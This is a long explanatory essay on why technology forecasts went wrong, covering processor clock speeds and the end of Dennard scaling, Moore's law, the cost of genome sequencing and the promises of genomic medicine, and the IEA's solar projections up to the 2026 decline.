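Others expected much the same. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* noted that the clock speed of Intel's previous processor design had risen almost ninefold over its life. A similar rise would bring the new Pentium 4 to 8–10 GHz in five years. Intel (2001) forecast in June that speeds would approach 20 GHz by about 2007, and described the pace of silicon development as "accelerating, not decelerating". In August, Otellini (2001), a senior Intel executive, told developers in *Keynote Transcript* that the Pentium 4 design would reach 10 GHz in its lifetime. The industry's joint planning document for 2001 projected 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016 (reproduced in Kahng, 2002).

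The table compares these forecasts and some earlier ones by Intel with the fastest Intel processors on sale.

| Forecast made in | Target year | Forecast (GHz) | Actual (GHz) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | 1996 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 1989 | 2000 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1996 | 2000 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 1996 | 2006 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2000 | 2005–2010 | 10 | just under 4 |
| 2001 | 2007 | nearly 20 | just under 4 |
| 2001 (industry plan) | 2016 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

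Before 2000, Intel's forecasts of clock speed had been too low, once by a factor of six. Anyone who learned from those errors would have raised the next forecast just as the trend was about to end. The 1996 forecast for 2006 was nearly perfect, but only because clock speeds grew faster than expected until 2000 and then almost stopped growing.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For a long time, making transistors smaller almost automatically made clocks faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out the reasoning. It assumes that engineers reduce every dimension of a circuit, and its voltage, by a factor s, typically 1.4 per generation.

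- The same area then holds s² times as many logic gates, the small circuits that carry out single logical operations.
- Each gate can switch s times as fast.
- Each switch uses 1/s³ of the energy. This energy is proportional to capacitance, which falls by s, and to the square of the voltage, which falls by s².

The heat per unit of area is the product of the three:

s² × s × 1/s³ = 1

A new generation of chips could therefore have twice as many gates, running 40% faster, without getting hotter. Moore had anticipated part of this in 1965, when he argued that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area.

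The rule depends on lowering the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of s, so the heat per unit of area rises by a factor of s² × s × 1/s = s², which means it doubles with every generation.

Leakage kept engineers from lowering the voltage much further. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a certain threshold voltage. When engineers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast. But heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier even when the switch is off. At room temperature, this leakage current grows tenfold each time the threshold falls by 0.06 volts in an ideal transistor, or by slightly more in a real one. The ideal figure depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't change it. The insulating layers had also become so thin that electrons could pass straight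 through them. The lithography expert Chris Mack writes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that the rule began to fail in the early 2000s, as transistors shrank below 100 nm.

By then processors were already producing almost as much heat as air cooling could remove. Voltages had stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, although Dennard's rule called for lower ones. Designers had also divided each instruction into smaller steps, which raised clock speeds faster than better transistors alone would have. In the early 1980s, a 7-watt processor had seemed extremely hot. Two decades later, processors were approaching 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the physical limit of air cooling.

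Some warnings appeared in the same year as the boldest forecasts. In November 2001 Intel (2001) presented a new transistor to address "critical power issues". In his 2003 talk Moore called the growth of leakage power "a steep exponential", and that October an article in ACM Queue (2003) calculated that chips would need prohibitive amounts of power if designers kept doubling their logic and raising clock speeds as before. A year later, Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) relayed reports that Intel, whose fastest chip then ran at 3.6 GHz, had abandoned a planned 4 GHz Pentium.

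Manufacturers turned to putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. IBM reached 4.7 GHz in 2007, which the National Research Council treated as a possible exception, and today's fastest desktop processors slightly exceed 6 GHz in short bursts. The industry's planners were slow to lower their forecasts. In 2005 they still expected clock speeds to grow about 17% a year. They cut this to 8% in 2007 and 4% in 2011, although clock speeds had barely risen since 2004.

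The rest of Intel's December 2000 announcement held up well. By early 2008 Intel was selling a two-core processor with 410 million transistors. The industry's plan, *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), was also nearly right about transistor density in 2016. It predicted a mass-market processor with 3.1 billion transistors on 140 square millimetres, and Apple's phone processor of that year had 3.3 billion on 125. But its forecast of clock speed was wrong by a factor of seven.

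### Is Moore's law dead?

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said it was alive. Huang was talking about the price of chips and Gelsinger about the number of transistors in a package, so both could have been right. Whether the law still holds is a separate question for density, cost and the time between generations.

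Transistor **density** has kept rising, but much more slowly. By 2019 Intel could fit more than 100 million transistors on a square millimetre, and IBM has since made test chips with 333 million, according to McKenzie (2023). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm generation in late 2025, three years after its 3 nm generation, and says a typical mixed chip is only about 15% denser. Doubling every two years would have multiplied density by 2.8 over those three years. One reason for the slowdown is that memory cells have almost stopped shrinking.

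Counting transistors per product gives a better result. Nvidia's leading AI processor had 54 billion transistors in 2020, and its 2026 successor has 336 billion, so the count doubled every 2.3 years. But the newer product joins two large pieces of silicon, and the number of transistors per piece doubled every 3.7 years.

Cost per transistor gives the strongest support to those who declared the law dead. In 2015 Mack wrote that for a decade the cost of a given area of finished silicon had risen by about 10% a year while the area per transistor fell by 25% a year, making each transistor about 17% cheaper every year. Mack suspected that this decline might end in 2015. In 2023 a Google engineer estimated that it had ended even earlier, at the 28 nm generation of about 2012. For the 2 nm generation, press reports put the rise in wafer prices at anywhere from 10% to 50%. With a 15% gain in density,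 that makes each transistor between 4% cheaper and 30% more expensive.

Moore had expected money to become the main constraint. In 1995 he noted that a typical piece of factory equipment had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. An extreme ultraviolet machine now costs more than $150 million, and McKenzie puts the price of TSMC's 2 nm plant at $33 billion. Moore also extended the industry's sales trend, which had chips making up 10% of the world economy by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He concluded that growth had to slow, and wrote that a share much above 1% would surprise him. Chip sales in 2025 came to roughly 0.7% of world output. Moore's ceiling was reliable because he based it on the size of the world economy, which chip sales could not exceed.

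**The time between generations** first shortened and then lengthened. In 2003 Moore was amazed that new generations were arriving every two years instead of every three. The 2001 roadmap had treated this as temporary and assumed an immediate return to three years. Intel kept to two years, with new generations in 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2009, and began to fall behind only in the 2010s. Its 10 nm generation didn't reach volume production until 2019. TSMC started its last four generations in 2018, 2020, late 2022 and late 2025, so the three-year interval has returned about two decades later than the roadmap assumed.

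People who said in the early 2010s that costs had stopped falling were roughly right, but those who expected density to stop rising then were too early. By 2026 progress on all three measures had slowed, though density had not reached a limit.

### Why the clock limit held

Physics contributed to the limits on both printing and clock speed, through the blurring of light in one case and heat in the other. But the limit on heat also depends partly on what customers will accept. Enthusiasts who cool their processors with liquid helium, for example, have run them above 9 GHz.

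The limits differed more in what engineers could change. The resolution formula includes lens aperture and a process factor as well as wavelength, and in 1977 neither the aperture nor the process factor was close to a physical limit. Engineers controlled heat mainly by lowering the voltage, which they had already reduced from 12 volts to less than 2 by 2000. The effect of temperature on electrons limited further reductions, and no better lens or resist could change that effect. Leakage grew exponentially as the voltage fell further.

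Chipmakers also had less reason to try to overcome the limit on clock speed. They could use the extra transistors to add cores, which gave customers more computing power without a faster clock, at least for work that could be divided among the cores. They had no comparable substitute for finer printing, so they kept spending on it even as each new machine cost more.

A forecaster in 2000 could have seen some of this coming by looking at the power consumption of each new processor and how much further the voltage could be cut. Clock speeds would not have helped, since they were still rising steeply. Even with the power and voltage figures, it was hard to be confident. In 2003 Moore guessed that the supply voltage would stop falling at around one volt, which is roughly where processors still run, but he added that he had been wrong about many other supposed limits.

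## What did forecasters get wrong about DNA sequencing and genomic medicine?

Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 900-fold, compared with the fourfold drop expected under Moore's law. The cost then fell slowly for most of the 2010s, so forecasts made only a few years apart could differ enormously. Changes in medicine did not follow the timing of these cost declines.

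### What the cost series counts

The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long and uses four chemical letters. Laboratories break the DNA into short fragments, read them, and use software to work out where each one belongs. Because the machines make errors, laboratories read each stretch several times on average, and this average is called coverage.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has published the standard cost series since 2001. As Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, the institute calculates the "cost per genome" by multiplying what its sequencing centres spend per million bases by 3,000 and by the coverage needed. Until 2009, most of the DNA behind the figures was not human.

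NHGRI's cost series includes labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of the machines spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, the development of new technology, and the analysis that finds and interprets a person's genetic variants. A hospital needs that analysis, so it pays more than the curve shows.

The switch to new sequencing machines around 2008 also complicates the cost series. Most of the new machines read 75–150 bases at a time instead of 500–600, and needed thirtyfold coverage instead of sixfold. The cost per base therefore fell 26-fold between October 2007 and April 2008, but the cost per genome fell only fivefold.

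### The genome project at its midpoint

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year international effort. In the popular story, it had sequenced only 1% of the genome by its midpoint and looked hopeless, but 1% is seven doublings from 100%. Kurzweil says the data doubled every year while the cost halved. In a 2007 blog post, akkartik wrote that the project had sequenced 1% after nine years.

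The share of the genome sequenced didn't double every year from 1997, although seven yearly doublings would have ended in 2004, close to the project's actual finish in 2003. The project's October 1998 plan listed 180 million finished bases, or 6% of the genome, so the nine-year version is wrong. In June 2000 the project announced a draft covering about 90%. If the share was 1% in 1997, it had doubled roughly every six months. Part of this jump came from a looser standard, since a draft may contain more errors and gaps than finished sequence. The project spent much of the next three years correcting them.

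The low share of the genome sequenced by the midpoint was also a poor measure of progress. The planners had chosen to map the chromosomes and improve the methods first, and NHGRI's large pilot projects for human sequencing began only in 1996. Funding for its sequencing centres then rose from $23 million that year to about $130 million in 1999 and $199 million in 2002. Much of the growth in output therefore came from higher spending, although budgets grew far less than output did. The draft and finished sequence together cost about $450 million of the project's $2.7 billion, so having 1% of the sequence did not mean that only 1% of the work was done. The post by akkartik makes the same point about developing the technology.

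Some people thought the task was feasible. In 1998 the new company Celera planned to sequence the whole genome in three years for $300 million, according to a Macmillan textbook.

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes Kurzweil's story about biochemists in 1990 who had spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century. These sceptics were less naive than the story suggests. At a constant pace the work would have taken ten thousand years, so they were already assuming that sequencing would become about a hundred times faster, though they still underestimated the speedup. The project's planners did much better. In 1988 they proposed 15 years and $3 billion, and the project took 13 years and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. A 1985 workshop had guessed that it would cost about $100 million.

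The project was also called finished before the whole genome had been sequenced. Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?* lists 92% as sequenced in 2006, after the project had ended. Researchers completed the remaining 8% only in 2022, according to Miyatsu. The story is right that output grew exponentially in the late 1990s, but the project had planned a late start and funded a steep rise.

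### The cost curve since 2001

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, give the NHGRI figures up to May 2022. The halving times in the table are calculated from the first and last cost in each period.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sep 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| Oct 2007 – Oct 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
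| Oct 2011 – Apr 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 4 years |
| Jul 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 | $525 | 5 years |

Until 2007 the cost fell slightly faster than Moore's law. Then the centres replaced machines that used the older Sanger method with "next-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of short fragments in parallel. The gap between the last two rows comes from another change of equipment. In mid-2015 a new system from the manufacturer Illumina cut the cost by two thirds in one quarter. It used much the same chemistry but ran many instruments side by side.

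Earlier figures gave little warning of the collapse in sequencing costs in 2008. About two years before it, according to McElheny's *The Human Genome Project +5*, the geneticist Maynard Olson was longing for another "lurch" in the field. The slowdown after 2011 was just as hard to predict from earlier costs. One likely cause is that Illumina soon dominated the market, and by 2013 NHGRI had stopped tracking the two rival systems. With little competition, a manufacturer can improve its machines without passing on all of the savings.

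The NHGRI series still ends in 2022, so prices for 2025 and 2026 must come from other sources. *The Evolving Global Landscape of Genomic Initiatives* (House, Gaentzsch and Rickwood, 2025), a survey by the health-data company IQVIA, gives a lowest price of $100, which Ultima Genomics first offered in 2022. It puts the standard cost in 2022 at about $500. Manufacturers' advertised prices usually cover less than NHGRI's accounting. *迄今最全质量最高的人类基因组序列构建完成* (Zhang, 2026) gives a price of about $5,000 for a personal genome far more complete and accurate than the one finished in 2003.

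### Forecasts from 2011 and 2017

A forecaster who extended the previous four years' trend in October 2011 would have predicted that the cost would halve another 37 times by December 2026, to about four millionths of a cent. The table compares this with other simple forecasts. Those from 2017 start at that year's average cost of about $1,330.

| Forecast made in | Trend extended | May 2022 (actual: $525) | December 2026 | Error against $100 in 2026 |
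| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Since 2007 | $0.0001 | $0.00000004 | 2 billion times too low |
| 2011 | Since 2001 | $0.39 | $0.005 | 18,000 times too low |
| 2011 | Moore's law | $198 | $40 | 2.5 times too low |
| 2017 | Since 2001 | $44 | $1.70 | 60 times too low |
| 2017 | Flat, as since 2015 | $1,330 | $1,330 | 13 times too high |

If the fair price today is $500, the low forecasts are five times further off, and the flat forecast is less than three times too high. The 2022 comparison avoids this uncertainty because it uses NHGRI's own accounting throughout. In that comparison, the most extreme forecast is too low by a factor of almost 5 million, and the flat forecast is 2.5 times too high.

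The cost trend since 2007 mostly reflected a single change of technology, so extending it for fifteen years assumes an equally large change every few years. Using the whole series from 2001 greatly reduces the error but still counts that change as part of the normal pace. The 2017 forecast of flat costs was wrong in the opposite direction, because two and a half years without a clear fall did not mean that sequencing had reached its lowest cost.

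### The forecast of 2 billion genomes

Cheap sequencing led to forecasts of mass use. Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Big Data* that laboratories could sequence between 100 million and 2 billion human genomes by 2025. They started from about 250,000 genomes that laboratories had sequenced or begun sequencing. Many of these were exomes, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins.

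"Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?", published in 2015, considered three rates of growth in sequencing capacity. Capacity had doubled every seven months over the previous decade, Illumina expected it to double every twelve months, and Moore's law suggested every eighteen. Ten years at these rates would turn 250,000 genomes into 36 billion, 256 million or 25 million, respectively. The first figure is more than four genomes for every person alive, so the forecast had to be limited by the size of the population.

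Stephens and colleagues based that limit on an analogy with internet use. They thought up to 25% of people in developed countries, and half that share elsewhere, might have their genomes sequenced. That comes to about 1.2 billion people, but their upper estimate was 2 billion, a quarter of humanity. They also described the forecast as growth of four to five orders of magnitude, but the increase from 250,000 would be 400-fold to 8,000-fold.

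Nobody keeps a full count of sequenced genomes. The Broad Institute put the worldwide total of whole genomes at almost one million in 2018. In October 2026, *The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) reported that "many millions" of people had had an exome or genome sequenced. The US programme All of Us, one of the largest collections of whole genomes, held 535,000 in June 2026 (NIH, 2026).

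The output of sequencing machines gives a rough upper bound on the total. Illumina says its machines worldwide produced data equivalent to more than ten human genomes a minute in 2025, or a little over 5 million a year. If they had run at that rate since 2015 and read only whole human genomes, the total would still be under 60 million. Including other manufacturers' machines would raise that figure, as would counting exomes, which need less data than whole genomes. But Illumina's output was much lower in the earlier years, and its machines also read microbes, tumours and RNA. The true total is probably in the low tens of millions at most, so even the lower estimate was several times too high. A projection at the Moore's law rate, which gives 25 million, would have been much closer.

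The paper itself contained reasons for caution. The national plans it listed for England, Saudi Arabia, the US and China added up to little more than 2 million people. According to the paper, costs also had to fall by at least another factor of 10 to 100 before sequencing could reach hundreds of millions of people.

A more modest forecast did better. In 2020 IQVIA counted 38 million analysed genomes and expected 52 million by 2025. The count covered any method of analysis, including genotyping, which checks only selected positions. House and colleagues found that the initiatives reporting their size in both years had grown by 14.6 million people, close to the expected rise of 14 million.

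### What medicine was supposed to gain

When President Clinton announced the draft genome in June 2000, he said humankind was "on the verge of gaining immense new power to heal" (Tech Brew, 2025). He set no date, but Francis Collins, who led the US part of the project, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years and the first treatments perhaps five years after that. In 2001 Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted tests for up to a dozen common conditions by 2010. They also expected gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020, along with routine genetic prediction of how patients would respond to many drugs.

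According to BioWorld, many people had warned that medical progress would be slow, while the project's supporters used the prospect of cures to win federal funding.

Ten years on, Collins wrote that the consequences for clinical medicine had "thus far been modest", in a 2010 editorial quoted in Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?*. That year researchers at ETH Zurich, quoted by Medical Xpress (2010), said it would take decades to exploit the project's results. The tests Collins had predicted were on sale, but a study reported by BioEdge found that family history was a better guide to disease.

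By 2025 genomic medicine had made real but uneven gains. Britain's National Health Service uses whole-genome sequencing to diagnose rare diseases and guide cancer treatment, according to the Sanger Institute. House and colleagues report that sequencing gave 25% of participants in the British 100,000 Genomes Project a new diagnosis. But *PFMG2025*, an account of France's programme, names only the UK, Sweden and Denmark as countries whose population sequencing programmes had brought personalised medicine into the health system. Ara's *The human genome, 25 years later* (2026) concludes that the genome map has only partially met expectations.

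### Why treatment lagged behind sequencing

Sequencing quickly helped identify diseases caused by a single gene. Researchers knew the molecular basis of 61 genetic diseases in 1990 and 2,264 in 2003, according to C&EN (2013). Common diseases are harder because many variants each change the risk slightly, and diet, age and surroundings also affect it. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand count more than 70,000 variants with strong statistical links to human traits, most of them still poorly understood.

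Doctors can add up such small effects in a polygenic score, but the result is hard to act on. Wright and colleagues calculated scores for 28 common diseases and found that the average person is in the top 10% for about three of them, since a tenth of 28 is 2.8. If doctors treated everyone in the top tenth for any disease as high-risk, they would be monitoring most of the population.

A treatment may take decades to develop even after the cause of a disease is known. Researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, before the genome project began. The first drug to correct the faulty protein reached patients in 2012, and one that worked for most patients followed in 2019. Chemists had to find a molecule that worked, and researchers had to follow patients in trials long enough to show that it was safe and effective. Cheaper sequencing doesn't shorten either step by much, but it can help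 researchers choose what to test. House and colleagues report that drug candidates with genetic support are 63% more likely to win approval. If one candidate in ten normally succeeds, about one in six would succeed with genetic support, and most would still fail.

Regulators also ask for evidence that takes time to collect. In 2013 the testing company 23andMe could already read DNA cheaply, but the US Food and Drug Administration ordered it to stop selling its health reports until it had shown that they were accurate.

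### Were the promises early or wrong?

Defenders reply that the critics lost patience too soon. Gulf News' *The triumph of genomic medicine* makes this argument against a June 2010 *New York Times* article about how few cures the genome had brought, and cites the fall in sequencing costs. But falling costs are evidence that sequencing has improved, while the promise was about its use in medicine. Clinton's statement had no deadline, so defenders can always say it is too early to judge.

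Collins's forecasts for rare diseases and cancer can fairly be called too early. Genetic diagnosis did arrive for many rare diseases, mostly after 2010, and doctors now choose some cancer drugs by the mutations in a tumour. Genetic tests for a dozen common conditions existed by 2010, but they predicted too little to be of much use, and Britain is only now planning to build polygenic scores into its health service.

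The forecasts for 2020 were less accurate. Drugs designed from genetic findings have not transformed the treatment of high blood pressure or mental illness. Genetic prediction of drug responses has not become routine either. In surveys cited by House and colleagues, 98% of physicians thought such tests could help, but only 10% felt they had the knowledge and resources to use them. Calling these forecasts early would require a new date for them, and the ETH researchers' estimate of decades has held up better than the original estimates.

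## Why did energy agencies keep forecasting that solar growth would level off?

The best-known solar forecasters expected too little from falling costs, whereas genomics enthusiasts had expected too much. For most of two decades, the IEA projected that annual solar installations would stay near their latest level, but they kept growing. Installations are now expected to fall in 2026.

Solar capacity is the combined output of all installed panels in full sun, and additions are the capacity installed in a single year. The industry measures both in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. If additions stay the same each year, capacity still grows, but linearly rather than exponentially.

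### The record of the World Energy Outlook

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew the chart that made these projections notorious. It compares actual annual solar additions with those projected in the main scenario of *World Energy Outlook* editions going back to 2002. The actual line climbs steeply, while each projection branches off from that line and stays almost level. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey writes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA raised the starting point every year to match the latest data but never seemed to change the trend after the first year.

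The 2010 edition's main scenario had solar capacity reaching 57 GW in 2015, 110 GW in 2020 and 197 GW in 2025, according to Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026). That implies additions of about 11 GW a year from 2015 to 2020 and 17 GW a year from 2020 to 2025. The world had already installed roughly 17 GW in 2010. The implied additions leave out new panels that replace worn-out ones, but panels last 25 years or more, so this hardly affects the result before 2030.

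| Edition | Projected additions | Actual additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 11 GW a year, 2016–2020 | 98 GW a year |
| 2010 | 17 GW a year, 2021–2025 | 335 GW a year |
| 2018 | Falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 634 GW in 2025 |
| 2023 | 500 GW in 2030 | About 540 GW in 2024 |

In 2015, capacity passed the level that the 2010 edition had projected for 2025. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* reports that the 2018 edition projected a decline in annual additions from about 100 GW that year. In response, Hoekstra asked, "Do these guys ever learn?" They had to some extent by 2023, when the main scenario projected that annual additions would more than double by 2030, but additions passed the 2030 level in 2024.

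### How the projections came out flat

The IEA's main scenario in those years, the New Policies Scenario, assumed, as Koomey describes it, that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. In a second scenario the policies lapsed, and in a third governments adopted more ambitious ones. In the 2017 edition, renewing the policies almost doubled annual installations by 2040, and the more ambitious policies roughly doubled them again. Policy therefore seems to have been the main driver of solar growth in the IEA's model.

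Koomey objects that even that premise doesn't imply a flat line, because existing policies had already produced a decade of growth and keeping them should have produced more. A partial answer is that many policies of the time were targets or capped subsidies, and a target fixed in gigawatts stops causing growth once a country reaches it. But this could explain a slowdown after some years better than one that began immediately in every edition.

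Koomey also suspects that the IEA's model limited how much variable power a grid could take. This is a guess, but Koomey and colleagues did find three layers of arbitrary limits in the US government's 1999 energy model. Those limits held back wind power even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. Grids do have trouble absorbing large amounts of solar power, but in 2018 solar supplied only about 2% of the world's electricity, so such a limit should not yet have mattered in most countries.

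Cost assumptions made the forecasts worse. In *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016), Christian Breyer, a professor of solar economy, said the agency's figures for the cost of building plants were 20–30% too high. Tim Buckley, an energy finance analyst, said the IEA had solar costs falling 4% a year, when 5–10% was more likely. Both rates were too low. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports a fall that works out at 13% a year for fifteen years. At 4% a year, costs would have fallen by 46% over that period instead of 88%.

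Raising the starting point each year also hid the problem. Each new edition began at the right level, so its error looked small at first, and readers had to compare many editions to notice that they all missed in the same direction. Fitted ceilings that stay close to the latest observation hide errors in the same way. Forecasters may also have predicted a slowdown because people generally expect trends to flatten.

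### How production raises demand

The more panels factories make, the cheaper each one gets. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, and for solar panels Koomey puts it at 20–25%. In symbols, if X is cumulative production,

cost = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b)

where C₀ is the cost when production stood at X₀. A learning rate of 20% means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is 0.32.

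The flat projection of 2018 assumed that the world, which then had about 500 GW of solar panels, would add 100 GW a year. After twenty years the total would be 2,500 GW, which is five times as much, or 2.3 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost of panels would fall to 0.8^2.3, or about 60% of its starting value. At 25% it would fall to about half. The projection therefore implied that panels would fall to 50–60% of their starting price without any increase in annual purchases. Capacity actually reached about 2,800 GW after seven years, which would have taken twenty-three years at 100 GW a year.

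How fast this feedback drives growth depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose annual additions are proportional to cost^(−ε), where ε measures that response. Substituting the learning curve gives

dX/dt = kX^(bε)

with k a constant. If bε equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is larger, growth is superexponential, and if it is between 0 and 1, growth continues but the doubling time lengthens. With b at 0.32, exponential growth needs an ε of about 3.1, meaning that a 10% price cut raises annual sales by 39%. Additions stay flat only if ε is zero, so that cheaper panels attract no extra buyers at all.

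This simplification leaves out research and cheaper silicon, which also lowered costs, and subsidies, which created much of the early demand. It also treats ε as constant, but ε could fall once a country has plenty of solar power at noon, even if panels keep getting cheaper.

### Scenarios and actual forecasts

The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts. This defence is partly valid, because new policies caused part of the growth. In 2022, for instance, governments responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine by promoting renewables, and no scenario limited to earlier laws could have included that.

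But the IEA also publishes five-year market reports, which it does call forecasts. They cover all renewables, and solar and wind make up most of the growth. In 2016 the agency raised its five-year forecast by 13% and said it had "significantly increased" its expectations. Evans shows that the new forecast still had annual additions falling, from a record 153 GW in 2015 to 148 GW in 2016, 134 GW in 2017 and 131 GW in 2018. Actual additions were about 165 GW in 2016 and close to 180 GW in each of the next two years.

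The IEA did not always revise its forecasts upwards. In 2013 it forecast 132 GW for 2016, but in 2015 it lowered that figure to 124 GW. That year it also began to publish an "accelerated case". When asked about flat growth, Paolo Frankl, who headed the IEA's renewables division, said it was not the only possibility. The 2016 accelerated case put total renewable capacity at 3,031 GW in 2021, which was about the level the world reached by the end of that year. The IEA's analysts could describe this outcome, but they treated it as the exception.

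Later forecasts missed by more. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* (Gabbatiss, 2022) compares three successive forecasts for 2022–2026, giving 1,092 GW in the 2020 report, 1,496 GW in 2021 and about 1,920 GW in 2022. On the IEA's recent figures, 2024, 2025 and 2026 alone will add about 2,200 GW, twice what the 2020 report expected for all five years. These errors look much like the errors in the scenarios, but they can't be excused on the grounds that scenarios aren't forecasts.

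### The solar hopes of the 1970s

An earlier generation had made the opposite mistake, expecting solar to grow faster than it did. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government set up a programme to make solar panels cheap. It aimed for a price of 50 cents a watt, in 1975 dollars, and an industry producing half a gigawatt a year by the mid-1980s. In 1986 the world produced about a twentieth of that amount. World production reached half a gigawatt around 2002, and the price reached the target, adjusted for inflation, around 2010.

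When President Carter inaugurated solar water heaters on the White House roof in June 1979, he set a goal of getting 20% of the country's energy from the sun and other renewables, such as hydropower and wood, by 2000. In 2000 these sources together supplied about 6%, roughly the same share as in 1979, and solar alone supplied about 0.1%. The goal assumed expensive oil and steady public support, but oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, the Reagan administration cut solar research, and Congress let the tax credits for home solar heating expire.

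US government projections of solar output reflected how optimistic people were about solar at the time. *Energy experts are hilariously bad at forecasting solar installations* reproduces Steffen Christensen's chart of these projections. The one from 1979 seems to come closest to what happened. Those from 1994 to 2011 show no boom, and those from 2013 and 2015 are still too low. The 1979 projection was probably accurate by luck, because the conditions behind that year's optimism were gone within a decade. By the 1990s, forecasters had seen so many solar promises fail that another twenty years of stagnation must have seemed a safe guess.

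### The fall in 2026

In the first week of November 2026, *Chart of the Day* (Hannam, 2026) presented a new book on the IEA's record of underestimating solar power. The same week, the IEA published a report in which solar additions fall.

Growth in annual solar additions had already slowed, from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to figures from the industry association SolarPower Europe reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The table gives the main counts and forecasts in gigawatts, including those from the research company BloombergNEF (BNEF).

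| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | 2030 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEA | About 540 | 634 | 547 | 632 |
| BNEF | – | 655 | 556 | 658 |
| SolarPower Europe | 595 | 664 | 612 | – |

*Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) compares the IEA and BNEF forecasts, which date from November. SolarPower Europe's forecast, from pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*, is several months older.

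The counts differ partly because some organisations rate panels by their direct current (DC) output and others by the alternating current (AC) that reaches the grid, which is lower. China's official total for 2025 is 315 GW in AC terms, while BNEF counts 383 GW. Statisticians also revise their totals. In the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), additions in 2025 were only just above 600 GW, which would make the fall in 2026 about 10% instead of 14%. A forecaster who took the 2025 figure from one organisation and the 2026 figure from another could easily calculate a decline twice as large, or no decline at all.

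The solar forecasts for 2026, by contrast, were too high. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) lists BNEF's successive forecasts for that year, which were 649 GW in December 2025 and again in August, 584 GW in October, and 556 GW at the end of November. Jenny Chase and colleagues at BNEF called 2026 "the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic". Extending the 2022–2025 growth rate of about 40% a year would have given about 930 GW.

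China's industry association did better, forecasting in February that the country would install 180–240 GW AC, according to Caixin's *China's New Solar Power Capacity to Drop for First Time* (2026). BNEF was then forecasting 341 GW DC and has since cut that to 243 GW DC, or about 200 GW AC.

### Policy or a ceiling?

China accounts for the entire fall in solar installations forecast for 2026. BNEF's figures imply that installations in the rest of the world will rise 15%, from 272 GW in 2025 to 313 GW in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a worldwide ceiling.

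The immediate cause in China was a change in how solar power is priced. Patel (2026), in *Chart*, explains that plants finished before June 2025 received a fixed price, while later ones have to compete for contracts at much lower prices or sell on the open market. Developers rushed to finish before the deadline, and installations fell from 93 GW in May 2025 to 14 GW in June.

The rush exaggerates the fall that followed. China added 72 GW in the first half of 2026, about 140 GW (66%) less than a year earlier, according to SustainabilityOnline's *China adds less solar, wind energy capacity in 2026*. Compared with the first half of 2024, when no deadline was near and China added about 102 GW, the drop is only about 30 GW, or 30%. The rush therefore accounts for nearly four fifths of the fall from 2025, which leaves about 30 GW still to be explained.

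In a LinkedIn post that Patel quotes, the energy consultant David Fishman called it a "major oversimplification" to blame weak demand, because developers and banks were still working out how to finance plants without a guaranteed price. If he is right, construction should recover as they learn. After China cut subsidies in 2018, installations fell for two years and then grew to new records. Policy has also held back solar in other countries, including the US and Pakistan, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). pv magazine usa's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) reports that American additions had already dropped 14% in 2025.

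There is also good evidence of a limit to solar growth. Solar panels in one region all produce at the same hours, so each new panel lowers the price when it has electricity to sell. In Spain the price was negative for 397 of about 1,080 daylight hours in the first quarter of 2026, as pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026) reports. Grid operators increasingly order plants to switch off, a practice called curtailment. Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026* attributes a rise in Chinese emissions to wasted wind and solar power.

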